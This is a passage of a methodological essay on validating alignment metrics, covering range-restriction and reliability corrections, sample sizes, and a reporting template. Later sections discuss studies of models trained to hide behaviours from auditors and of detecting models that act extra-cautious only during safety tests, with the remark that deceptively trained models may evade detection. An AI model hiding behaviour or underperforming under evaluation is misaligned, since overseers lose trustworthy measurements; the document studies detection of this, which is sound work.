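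The correction also magnifies random error. *Effect Sizes and Artifacts*, another chapter of the same book, points out that dividing a correlation by a number below 1 divides its sampling error by the same number. The simplest way to allow for this is to correct both ends of the confidence interval. For eight models from the top fifth and an r of 0.53, Fisher's interval runs from −0.28 to 0.90. After correction, r is 0.80 and the interval runs from −0.53 to 0.97. The evidence that any relationship exists is as weak as before, even though the corrected r is much larger.

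The assumption of a straight-line relation with equal scatter matters more here because the correction extends the line to models that nobody tested. If honesty levels off among the best models, a correction based on them will underestimate how well the metric works among weaker models.

### When the selection was on something else

Researchers often choose the most capable models, the most popular ones or those that passed a safety review, but they rarely choose models by the metric they are validating. Selection on a third variable, such as capability or popularity, causes indirect range restriction, which Le and Schmidt (2006) call the most common type of range restriction in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*.

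Indirect selection usually narrows the metric's range much less. If q is the correlation between the metric and the variable used for selection, and u_z is the narrowing on that variable, then

u² = 1 − q²(1 − u_z²)

Taking the top half of models on the metric itself gives a u of 0.60. Taking the top half on a capability score that correlates 0.5 with the metric gives a u of 0.92. Suppose a laboratory selected its models on the capability score and observed a correlation of 0.30. A reader who knows only that the laboratory "tested the better half of its models" might use a u of 0.60 and correct the correlation to 0.46, but the right u of 0.92 would raise it only to 0.32.

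Case 2 can also correct too little. It works only if selection leaves the slope between metric and outcome unchanged, and selection on a third variable may change it. *Indirect Selection*, from the same textbook, simulates a metric and an outcome that correlate at 0.50 with each other and each correlate at 0.8 with a third variable. Dropping roughly the bottom third of units on the third variable lowers the correlation between metric and outcome to 0.25. Case 2 would raise it only to about 0.31.

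Noise in the metric can also make the correction too small. Selection on another variable narrows the spread of what the metric measures but leaves the metric's random errors as large as before. The observed scores therefore narrow less than the true ones, and a formula that uses the observed u underestimates the narrowing. In simulations of indirect selection, Le and Schmidt found that a formula allowing for this was more accurate than Case 2.

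There are several formulas for indirect selection because it can work in several ways. Some assume that the third variable affects the outcome only through what the metric measures. Others, such as the "Case V" correction in *Not Restricted to Selection Research*, use the narrowing of both the metric and the outcome. Their results can differ considerably. In *Indirect Selection*, the correlation between SAT quantitative scores and ACT scores is 0.49 among people with high SAT verbal scores and 0.61 in the full sample. One formula corrects the 0.49 to 0.57 and the other to 0.69, and without the full sample nobody could tell which was closer.

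### The dispute over hiring tests

In research on hiring, psychologists spent decades making range corrections that may have been far too large. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined the meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, and lowered most of the leading estimates by 0.10 to 0.20. They started from an influential summary that Schmidt and Hunter had published in 1998. Here is how two of its figures came about, along with the new estimates:

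| Correlation with job performance | Cognitive ability tests | Structured interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Corrected for unreliable job ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Also corrected for narrow range (1998 figure) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sackett and colleagues' estimate | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The range correction for ability tests came from Hunter, who in 1983 analysed some 500 studies of a US government test but had no scores for job applicants. He pooled employees from many jobs to estimate how much applicants' scores varied, and concluded that the scores of employees in a typical study varied only 0.67 times as much, a ratio known as u. But employers had not used the test to hire these people, so any selection was indirect. To produce a u of 0.67, employers would have had to hire on something that correlated 0.8 with the test and accept only one applicant in 20. The highest correlations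 Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods were about 0.5. In a later set of 264 studies of the same test, u was 0.94.

Researchers had calculated u for structured interviews from 14 of 245 studies and applied it to all 245. Sackett and colleagues object that u is usually known only for studies of applicants, whom employers may have selected on the measure being tested. Most hiring studies test people who already have the job, and the narrowing in those studies is probably slight. A later meta-analysis of interviews assumed that employers in such studies had hired the top 5% of applicants, although its studies of applicants implied a figure of about 50%. This assumption and the correction for unreliable ratings together raised the correlation from an observed 0.36 to 0.70.

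Removing range corrections explains only part of the change in the table. For ability tests, it lowered the estimate from 0.51 to 0.36, and the rest of the change comes from using other studies and a wider range of jobs. For interviews, the original studies alone would now give 0.37, and newer studies raised the estimate to 0.42.

Replies to the article were divided. Oh and colleagues read it as advising against range corrections for studies of current employees in general, and described settings where the range would narrow substantially. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues answered that they support correction whenever researchers have the necessary information, and that they think those settings are uncommon. Other critics said that most studies of current employees do need correcting, and that many reports include the standard deviations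 required. In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* (2023), Schoen welcomed the lower estimates but still called using corrected figures to select people "a dubious practice".

Much of this dispute is about how employers hired people decades ago, which many of the studies did not record and no formula can recover. In what Sackett and colleagues regard as the most extreme plausible case of indirect selection, the ability estimate rises from 0.31 to 0.34 and the interview estimate from 0.42 to 0.45. Someone who thinks employers often hired on a close substitute for the ability test would expect a larger increase.

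When the information needed for a correction is missing, Sackett and colleagues prefer not to correct, because they would rather slightly underestimate a correlation than greatly overestimate it. That is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on a test, but less clearly cautious for a laboratory deciding whether to abandon a safety metric, since an underestimate might lead it to discard a useful warning sign. A range of plausible corrections, like theirs, helps more with that decision than a single figure.

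### Correct for noise

Random error usually weakens a correlation too. The standard correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(R_metric × R_outcome)

Suppose a metric has a reliability of 0.7, the outcome has a reliability of 0.6, and their observed correlation is 0.40. The corrected correlation is 0.40 / √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.62. It estimates how strongly the two would correlate if researchers could measure both without error.

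A laboratory that plans to use the metric will never have an error-free version of it, so 0.62 overstates how well the metric will predict in practice. Researchers who study hiring normally correct only for noise in the outcome. Here, that means dividing 0.40 by √0.6, which gives 0.52. The 0.62 is relevant to a different question, such as whether two benchmarks measure the same ability.

The result depends heavily on the reliability chosen. In the hiring studies, some researchers put the reliability of supervisors' ratings at 0.52 and others at 0.60. The lower figure raises every correlation by 39% and the higher one by 29%. The reliability must also come from units as varied as those in the study, because it falls when the range narrows. If the metric is an average of five runs, the correction needs the reliability of a five-run average, not of a single run.

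Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If shared errors have raised the correlation, the correction raises it further.

### When the corrected correlation is above one

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tried Spearman's correction on two scores meant to show how hard an image is for a classifier to learn. One is the size of the classifier's error early in training, and the other is how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates during training. The images came from CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 100 classes and about 500 training images in each. Both scores vary with the random seed used in training, so Li and Ni averaged each score over two seeds and estimated its reliability from how closely the scores from the two seeds agreed.

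In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation. The largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and one was −0.06. A true reliability can't be negative, but an estimate can be if results happen to vary more between seeds than between images. Dividing by a number that may fall just above zero occasionally gives an enormous result. Li and Ni proved that this makes the correction's average squared error infinite, even when researchers estimate the correlation and the reliabilities from separate seeds.

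They propose a rule for deciding whether to correct:

1. Test whether each reliability is clearly above zero, using an F-test at the 0.1 level. This compares how much the units differ from each other with how much repeated measurements of one unit differ.
2. If either reliability fails, report the observed correlation and state that no correction was possible.
3. If both pass, divide by the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities instead of the estimates, so that any error is more likely to make the correction too small than too large.
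4. Cut off any result beyond −1 or +1.

When the noise in a score changes with the score's size, researchers compute a second upper bound by resampling the units and use the larger of the two bounds.

The rule helps only when there are enough data to estimate reliability well. In simulations with 500 units and a reliability of 0.2, it reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 units, it made no correction in 87% of runs, and its error was about the same as with no correction. Correcting so rarely made it less accurate than another method when the true correlation was 0.8, with an error of 0.42 compared with 0.29.

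Studies of whole models usually have far fewer than 50 units. With eight models measured twice each, a reliability estimate must exceed 0.62 to pass the test. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 for the metric and 0.7 for the outcome. Their upper bounds are then 0.93 and 0.89, so the rule raises an observed correlation of 0.40 only to 0.44, while Spearman's formula raises it to 0.53. Eight models are too few to determine how much of the difference between 0.44 and 0.53 is justified.

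A corrected correlation can fall between −1 and +1 and still be wrong. In the image study, the errors of the two scores from the same seed had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation, errors correlated about this strongly raised the estimate by 0.15. Li and Ni therefore do not treat the results for single classes as usable estimates, even under their own rule. To get a better estimate, they used all 50,000 training images and took one score from one seed, the other score from a second seed, and the reliabilities from two more. The observed correlation was 0.64 and the corrected one 0.88. Other ways of dividing the seeds gave corrected correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with Spearman's formula. The corrected correlations are reasonably consistent, though nobody knows the true one.

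### Ninety SAEs and a correlation that vanished

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares 90 SAEs from three language models and reports a weak correlation that could have several causes. Each SAE's explanation score was its average accuracy over 100 features on a form of detection test.

The outcome was a steering score. The researchers amplified a feature while the language model wrote a response, and an AI judge rated the response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the feature's concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The score combines the three ratings and is zero if any of them is.

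Across all 90 SAEs, explanation scores and steering scores had a τ of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the SAE with the higher explanation score steered better in about 65% of pairs. The researchers call this relatively weak. If both scores were normally distributed, this τ would correspond to a Pearson's r of about 0.45, similar to many correlations in hiring research.

Noise may have weakened the correlation of 0.298. Average steering scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so most attempts at steering must have failed or nearly failed, leaving little room for SAEs to differ. The paper does not report how much an SAE's steering score would change with different features or instructions. Without that measure of reliability, readers cannot tell whether 0.298 understates the relationship.

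Sparsity probably explains part of the relationship. When the researchers compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average τ fell to 0.17. In the sparsest group τ was 0.54, and in the two least sparse groups it was slightly negative. The "95% CI" given for each group is the range expected from random shuffling if there were no relationship, so it does not show how uncertain the estimate is. For the sparsest group, it runs from −0.37 to 0.37, which does not include the estimate of 0.54.

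The researchers then looked for features that steer well. They amplified each feature after a neutral phrase and measured the change in the language model's confidence in its most likely next token. They tried several sets of the features that changed this confidence most and kept the set that steered best for each SAE. Average steering scores roughly doubled or more, to between 0.29 and 0.40, but τ was now −0.069, with an interval of −0.202 to 0.067. The researchers conclude that for the most effective steering features, interpretability is "at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental".

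The correlation might instead be weak because selecting features narrowed the range of scores. The range of explanation scores did not change, because both analyses use the same scores for the same 90 SAEs. The researchers did not recalculate those scores for the selected features, so they never tested whether the features that steer best are easy to explain. Steering scores might have become more alike after selection, leaving mostly noise in their ranking. There is no sign of this in the published averages, where the gap between the highest and lowest of the three language models grew from 0.04 to 0.11. But three averages are little evidence of how much the 30 SAEs within each language model differ.

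A more convincing explanation is that the two analyses measured different outcomes. The first used the steering score, while the second used each SAE's percentage gain over its earlier score. Suppose three SAEs, from least to most interpretable, improve from 0.10 to 0.30, from 0.15 to 0.40 and from 0.20 to 0.50. The steering score rises with interpretability both before and after selection, so τ is +1 both times. But the gains are 200%, 167% and 150%, so τ between interpretability and gain is −1.

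More generally, ranking SAEs by percentage gain is the same as ranking them by the logarithm of the later score minus the logarithm of the earlier one. If explanation scores correlate equally with both logarithms, and both have the same spread, their correlation with the difference is zero. We might therefore expect a τ near zero if interpretability predicted steering just as well after selection as before. The gains are also noisy, because the researchers chose the best of several sets for each SAE, and some sets had very few features.

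The paper does not report the τ between explanation scores and the steering scores after selection, which could distinguish between these readings. It plots each SAE's percentage gain but reports steering scores only as averages. Anyone who had each SAE's starting score could multiply it by one plus the gain to get the score after selection, then compute the missing τ. If τ is still about 0.3, the change of outcome explains the result. If it is near zero, the next step is to compare the spread and reliability of steering scores before and after selection. If the scores are still varied and reliable after selection, the near-zero τ would support the paper's conclusion, at least for whole SAEs.

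### When to show a corrected value

Authors should always report the observed correlation, whether or not they correct it. A correction for narrow range is worth adding when the metric will be used on a more varied population than the one tested, the authors have measured how varied that population is, and they know how the tested units were chosen. If they borrowed u from other studies or guessed it from how many units passed a filter, they should show results for several plausible values instead of picking one. If the metric will be used only on units like those tested, a range correction would be misleading even if its inputs were accurate.

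To correct a correlation for noise, authors need reliabilities that are clearly above zero and were measured on the same kind of units, and with the same number of repeats, as the correlation. The metric and the outcome must not share a judge or a training run. Authors should also say whether they corrected for noise in the outcome alone or in the metric as well.

Suppose a laboratory has tested 40 models that scored in the top fifth on its metric, and wants to know whether to use the metric on every model it trains. It could write: "r = 0.53 among the 40 models tested (95% interval 0.26 to 0.72). The metric's standard deviation among these models was 0.47 times its standard deviation among all our models. If the same linear relation holds across all our models, r among them would be about 0.80 (0.50 to 0.91)." A reader who doubts that the relation is linear throughout, or who only wants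 to choose among the top models, can still use the uncorrected r.

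## Design, stress-test and report a validation study for an alignment metric

A laboratory can avoid most of the problems described so far if it plans its study before collecting any data. Some of them, such as a missing middle, are hard to repair afterwards. Suppose that the laboratory with the six-model table now wants to test properly whether its metric predicts misaligned behaviour. It should take these steps in order:

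1. Name the decision that the metric will inform, and the population of use.
2. Choose models by a rule that ignores their metric scores and their behaviour.
3. Include models from the middle of the range.
4. Work out how many models will give a narrow enough interval.
5. Fix the metric, the outcome and the pass marks in writing.
6. Test models that played no part in developing the metric.
7. Run the stress tests, whether or not the main result is good.

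### Start from the decision

Suppose the laboratory has to choose one of several release candidates every few months. The population of use is then its future candidates, which will probably resemble each other. Model F, which the laboratory fine-tuned to misbehave, therefore doesn't belong in the main analysis, though it would if the laboratory wanted to detect tampering in models from outside suppliers.

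If the laboratory releases its models with particular instructions and tools, it should test them that way. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, point out that the same model can behave differently in two products. Their coders rated 180 conversations from 0 to 2 on how well the model helped users check its answers. A prompt asking for this help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A ranking of models tested alone may therefore not hold for the products built on them.

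An outsider should be able to apply the rule for choosing models without seeing any scores. An example is "every candidate that reached final testing since January 2025". If the rule selects too many models, the laboratory can draw some of them at random. If it has to fine-tune models for the study, it should train some on small and moderate amounts of harmful data. It especially needs models that fill the gap between metric scores of 5 and 9 in the six-model table.

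### How many models?

The table gives the number of independent models needed for a 95% interval of a given width, calculated by Fisher's method. For an r of 0.5, a width of 0.4 means an interval from about 0.28 to 0.67.

| Expected r | Width 0.2 | Width 0.4 | Width 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 320 | 81 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 219 | 57 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 105 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 9 | 7 |

The expected r should be for the population in which the metric will be used, so this laboratory should plan for 0.5 or less, not for the 0.90 it got by including F. If it expected 0.9 and therefore tested only nine models, but r turned out to be 0.5, the confidence interval would run from −0.25 to 0.87. A study of related models needs even more of them, about three times as many in the earlier example with five models from each developer.

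Few laboratories will have 57 release candidates to test, and serious failures are rare in the ones they have. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a laboratory needs about 30,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The laboratory can count milder and more common misbehaviour instead, but then it needs evidence that the mild kind predicts the serious kind.

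Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, because they cannot confidently label a model's behaviour as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues consider several proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

### Where to find more models

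Every way of getting more models makes the study less realistic:

| Source | What it offers | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Public models from many developers | Ordinary training, wide variety | Many are old, small or closely related, and some do not allow access to their internals |
| Checkpoints saved during training | Large numbers at little cost | All come from one model, and the metric and the behaviour may both just follow training progress |
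| Copies fine-tuned on varying data | Control over the middle of the range | All share a base model |
| Models trained to misbehave | Known examples of rare failures | The behaviour may be unusually easy to detect |
| Small models trained from scratch | Hundreds of separate training runs | The tasks are simple and artificial |

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a large panel of 192 public chat models on eight safety benchmarks. Of these, 169 had responses for every benchmark, and 134 also had a valid score on every question the researchers kept. If those 134 models were independent, a correlation of r = 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.62.

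The panel's 192 models are far from independent. Five developers supplied 100 of them, and 36 came from Alibaba alone. Some models from one developer are fine-tuned versions of another's, and two entries appeared to be the same model under different names. If each of the panel's 36 developers counted as one data point, the interval would run from 0.21 to 0.71. The panel also includes few of the largest proprietary models. For example, it has GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano but not GPT-5.

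Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a small set of questions can reproduce a model's score on a full benchmark. They state that their study does not test predictive validity, so it does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. A laboratory could still use such a panel to estimate how a metric relates to behaviour across ordinary models, then check whether its own candidates roughly follow the same relationship.

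Models trained to misbehave can supply the failures that ordinary models lack, but the results depend heavily on the training method. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Although they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, interpretability tools revealed it much more clearly in some models than in others. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original training data, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises naturally. It was usually much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

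*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a related problem in 33 fine-tuned models. Training on a single narrow subject left traces so strong that an AI investigator could identify the subject even from the model's activations on unrelated text. The paper considers these traces stronger than realistic training would leave, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data.

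The sample size for these models also depends on what the study is testing. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, with four copies per behaviour. The sample size is closer to 14 than to 56 if the question is whether an auditing tool would find a new hidden behaviour, and it is one if the question is whether the tool would work on a new base model.

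Checkpoints can also be misleading because a model's behaviour may be temporary. In a Harvard study described below, many small networks appeared to follow a simple rule partway through training and then stop following it.

The laboratory should analyse each source separately and compare the slopes, because pooling deliberately misbehaving models with ordinary candidates in one correlation would repeat the mistake with model F. A similar slope in public models, fine-tuned copies and the few real candidates available is better evidence than a high correlation in any one of them.

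### Fix the metric, the outcome and the pass marks

To fix the metric's definition, the laboratory should write down everything that affects its value, including the network layer, the prompts and the averaging method. It should define the outcome by recording the test scenarios, who or what judges the responses, and what counts as misaligned.

Averaging several safety benchmarks into one outcome is risky because their scores can partly cancel. Among the 134 models, scores on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, had a strong negative correlation with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing OR-Bench-Hard made the combined score much more consistent. But the reversed version counts refusing harmless requests as a success, so it measures strictness more than safety. A laboratory has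 to decide which failure it cares about, and it can't use correlations to make that decision.

The laboratory should base its pass marks on the decision the metric will inform. It might require the metric to put at least 75% of pairs of ordinary candidates in the right order, with the lower end of the interval above 60%, and to outperform release date by at least ten percentage points. It should also record what it will do if the metric fails. A pass mark for the estimate alone is too easy to reach in a small study. With 12 models, a metric with a true rank correlation of 0.4 would produce an estimate of at least 0.6 about one time in five.

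### Test on new kinds of model, not just new models

A metric cannot be tested fairly on the models used to develop it. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their auditing tools on 12 of their 56 models, and those 12 covered six of the 14 behaviours. Of the other 44 models, only 32 have behaviours that the developers had not worked with. The results for those 32 are the better guide to how the tools would perform on new behaviours.

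In the Harvard study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. Every training example was compatible with two rules. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. The test strings had equal numbers but were not properly nested, such as "))((", so a network's answers showed which rule it had learned.

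The researchers tried to predict the rule from each network's attention patterns, which describe how much weight it gives to each part of the input. They used only the patterns on familiar strings. One predictor was whether any part of the network consistently distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. A second used five general attention statistics, and a third ignored the network's internals and used only its training settings, such as the number of layers. These are the AUROCs for networks left out of the fitting:

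| Predictor | Networks left out at random | Networks with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Bracket-tracking pattern | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

With random splits, the training settings seemed to be the best predictor, because most of the left-out networks were closely related to networks in the fitting data. For networks with new settings, the training settings predicted barely better than guessing. The internal predictors also did worse on these networks, but they kept much of their predictive value. Only six groups of settings could be scored in this harder test, so the exact figures are uncertain.

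For language models, the equivalent groups are developers and base models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their shortened benchmarks on randomly chosen models, so models from the same family could be on both sides of the split. A study that claims a metric works for a new developer's models should test it on developers whose models were all held out.

The Harvard study also shows why a good predictor may be a poor target for training. One type of bracket-tracking attention pattern predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule. But when Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, networks with that type followed the rule more often, so the pattern had been working against the rule. The networks in the bracket task had at most about 150,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They found that attention also predicted behaviour in 79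 larger networks trained to turn English statements into questions, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.76, but only on random splits.

### Run the stress tests

The laboratory should set a pass mark for each of these tests before seeing the main result:

- Remove each model in turn, then each developer or base model.
- Recompute the agreement among similar models, and by size of gap on the metric.
- Compare the metric with release date, general capability and any other predictor that costs almost nothing.
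- Measure both variables again with new prompts and a different judge.
- Check an outcome that the metric should not predict.
- Try models whose developers trained them to hide the behaviour, if anyone might have a reason to do so.

*RehearsalBench* is a useful example, although it concerns business forecasting and not alignment. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) had language models forecast the effects of changes to simulated bank call centres, such as adding evening staff. They then tested whether, among 12 models, those that forecast best on the simulations also forecast best on 33 real changes at organisations. They disguised the real cases so that the models would be less likely to know the results.

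| Check | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | at least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | above 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest correlation after dropping one source of real changes | at least 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Lowest correlation after dropping one model | at least 0.4 | 0.90 |
| p-value for any difference between models on the real changes | below 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Correlation without changes whose source a model had identified | at least 0.4 | 0.83 |

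Siddiqui and Perera fixed the first five pass marks on 29 October 2026, before running the simulations. They added the sixth on 2 November, when they already knew the simulation results, and settled the list of 33 changes the same day. An earlier screen had kept only ten of 38 candidate changes because models recognised the others. Siddiqui and Perera then disguised most of the others more heavily and brought them back. They fixed the new disguises before seeing any scores on real changes, which limits the scope for choosing favourable cases. The correlation over the original ten changes would show how much bringing the others back affected the result.

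Some of the pass marks were lenient. For example, if the models did not differ on the real changes, the fifth check would still pass one time in five. The third check is the most informative, because the correlation fell to 0.73 when the researchers dropped a source that supplied only two of the 33 changes.

The interval of 0.50 to 0.92 comes from resampling the real changes while keeping the same 12 models and their simulation scores, so it doesn't reflect how the correlation might differ with other models. Treating the 12 models as independent draws gives an interval of about 0.67 to 0.98 for that uncertainty alone, and an interval that covered both sources would be wider. Ten of the 12 models come from four developers, and none of the six checks leaves out all of one developer's models.

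These 12 models also can't show that the benchmark is good at choosing between close competitors. Both rankings have the same five models at the top, the same four in the middle and the same three at the bottom. A benchmark that put every model in the right group but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.88. Siddiqui and Perera report that the benchmark put 59 of the 66 pairs (89%) in the right order. That includes all 47 pairs of models from different groups, so it was right for only 12 of the 19 pairs within groups.

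They also compared the benchmark with simpler predictors. Ranking models by price put 67% of pairs in the right order, and ranking them by a leaderboard of human preferences did so for 60% of the pairs it covered. The leaderboard comparison was another late addition, because the original plan required a leaderboard that listed all 12 models. General capability or release date might predict the order better than either.

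Part of the agreement may come from the scoring method, which rewards accurate estimates of uncertainty in both settings. Models whose forecast ranges contained the true result more often in the simulations also tended to do so for the real changes (correlation 0.78). The study also did not test whether an organisation would do better by following a high-ranking model's advice.

### Express the errors in terms of the decision

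For a laboratory choosing between candidates, the natural measure is how much worse its choice is than the best one available. Among models A to E, the metric is lowest for A, which took 3 misaligned actions per 100 episodes, 2 more than the best candidate, B. The average for the five models is also 3, so the metric did no better than choosing at random would on average.

We can test forecasts in the same way, by leaving out each of the five candidates in turn, fitting a line to the other four and predicting the one left out. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 2.2 actions. Guessing the average of the other four, without using the metric, gives a smaller error, 1.8 actions.

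If the laboratory wants to flag dangerous models, it should choose a false-alarm rate it can accept and report how many failures the metric misses at that rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for models that hide their usual behaviour during a safety test. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some questions, and looked for patterns of refusals that would be unlikely for an ordinary model. They set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

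At that threshold, the method caught 57 of 61 runs in which the extra caution was selective, but only 11 of 31 in which it applied to every question. A single AUROC could have hidden this difference. A second test, which compared each model with its own earlier results, caught most of the remaining runs. But two tests can raise more false alarms than one, so a laboratory that used both would need to measure their combined false-alarm rate. The researchers warn that models trained to deceive might be harder to catch than models following an instruction.

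Estimating detection and false-alarm rates requires enough misbehaving and ordinary models. With five ordinary models, a single false alarm gives an observed rate of 20%. If a metric catches all of five misbehaving models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, since a metric with that rate would catch all five about 5% of the time. To show by the same standard that the detection rate is at least 90%, the metric would have to catch 29 out of 29 misbehaving models.

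Errors also matter more in situations that arise often. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed. They suggest multiplying each failure rate by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93% concerned sexual content. Multiplying these rates gives about one failure per 90,000 queries for self-harm and one per 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) These figures leave out severity, and one failure on self-harm may be much worse than one on sexual content.

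The most direct test of a metric is whether people or AI investigators make better decisions with it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an AI investigator identified a model's hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, but in 22.3% when it also had a tool meant to make the model more honest. Even tools that produced accurate evidence when tested separately did not always help, because the investigator used them too little or could not distinguish useful results from noise.

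### A reporting template

The template below has ten items, filled in for the original six-model study. Where the original claim left something out, the entry says so.

| Item | The six-model study |
|---|---|
| 1. Decision and population of use | Not stated; assumed here to be choosing among one laboratory's future release candidates |
| 2. Models and how the researchers chose them | Five ordinary candidates and one model fine-tuned to misbehave, all from one laboratory |
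| 3. Metric, and number of alternatives tried | One internal metric; alternatives not stated |
| 4. Outcome and judge | Misaligned actions per 100 test episodes; definition and judge not stated |
| 5. Pass marks and date fixed | None |
| 6. Spread of scores | Metric scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 |
| 7. Main result with interval | r = 0.90 (0.33 to 0.99); ρ = 0.71 (−0.36 to 0.97) |
| 8. Result in the population of use | r = 0.50 (−0.68 to 0.96) over the five ordinary candidates |
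| 9. Stress tests | Dropping F lowers r to 0.50; no tests of reliability, general capability or new models |
| 10. Errors in the decision | The lowest-scoring candidate was only average; typical forecast error of 2.2 actions, or 1.8 without the metric |

A study that uses explanation scores should report further details about how researchers produced them, and van der Ben and colleagues provide a checklist of these. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also have the study state which deployed systems its evidence covers, which in this case is none.

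The strongest claim these data support is roughly: "In a set of six models from one laboratory, the model fine-tuned to misbehave had the highest metric score and the most misaligned actions. Among the five ordinary candidates, the data do not show whether the metric predicts misaligned behaviour." Even the first result is weak evidence for the metric, because a useless metric would give that model the highest score one time in six.

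### Would this stop early research?

Someone developing a new metric could reasonably object that these demands are impossible to meet. Ideas often start with a handful of models, and a rule that nobody may publish with fewer than 57 would favour the richest laboratories and the metrics that need the least compute. It would also lead researchers to abandon some good metrics before anyone had tested them properly.

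The evidence required should depend on the claim. In an exploratory study, researchers can use six models, include one deliberately made to misbehave and try ten metrics, as long as they report all of this and call the result exploratory in both the abstract and the limitations. Most of the template takes almost no work to fill in because it covers facts the researchers already know. Publishing the scores for every model takes little more work and lets others add their own models later.

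The full protocol is for claims that support a release decision. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for interpretability in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They think interpretability could become a way to evaluate models, but only if its claims can be proved wrong, hold up when others repeat the work and predict failures not yet seen. They judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards.

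Laboratories will sometimes have to decide before such evidence exists. An unproven metric can still be useful if mistakes in one direction do little harm. A laboratory could examine high-scoring candidates more closely, which wastes some staff time when the metric is wrong. It should not skip an examination because a score is low, since the six-model study gives no reason to think that a low score means a candidate is safe.
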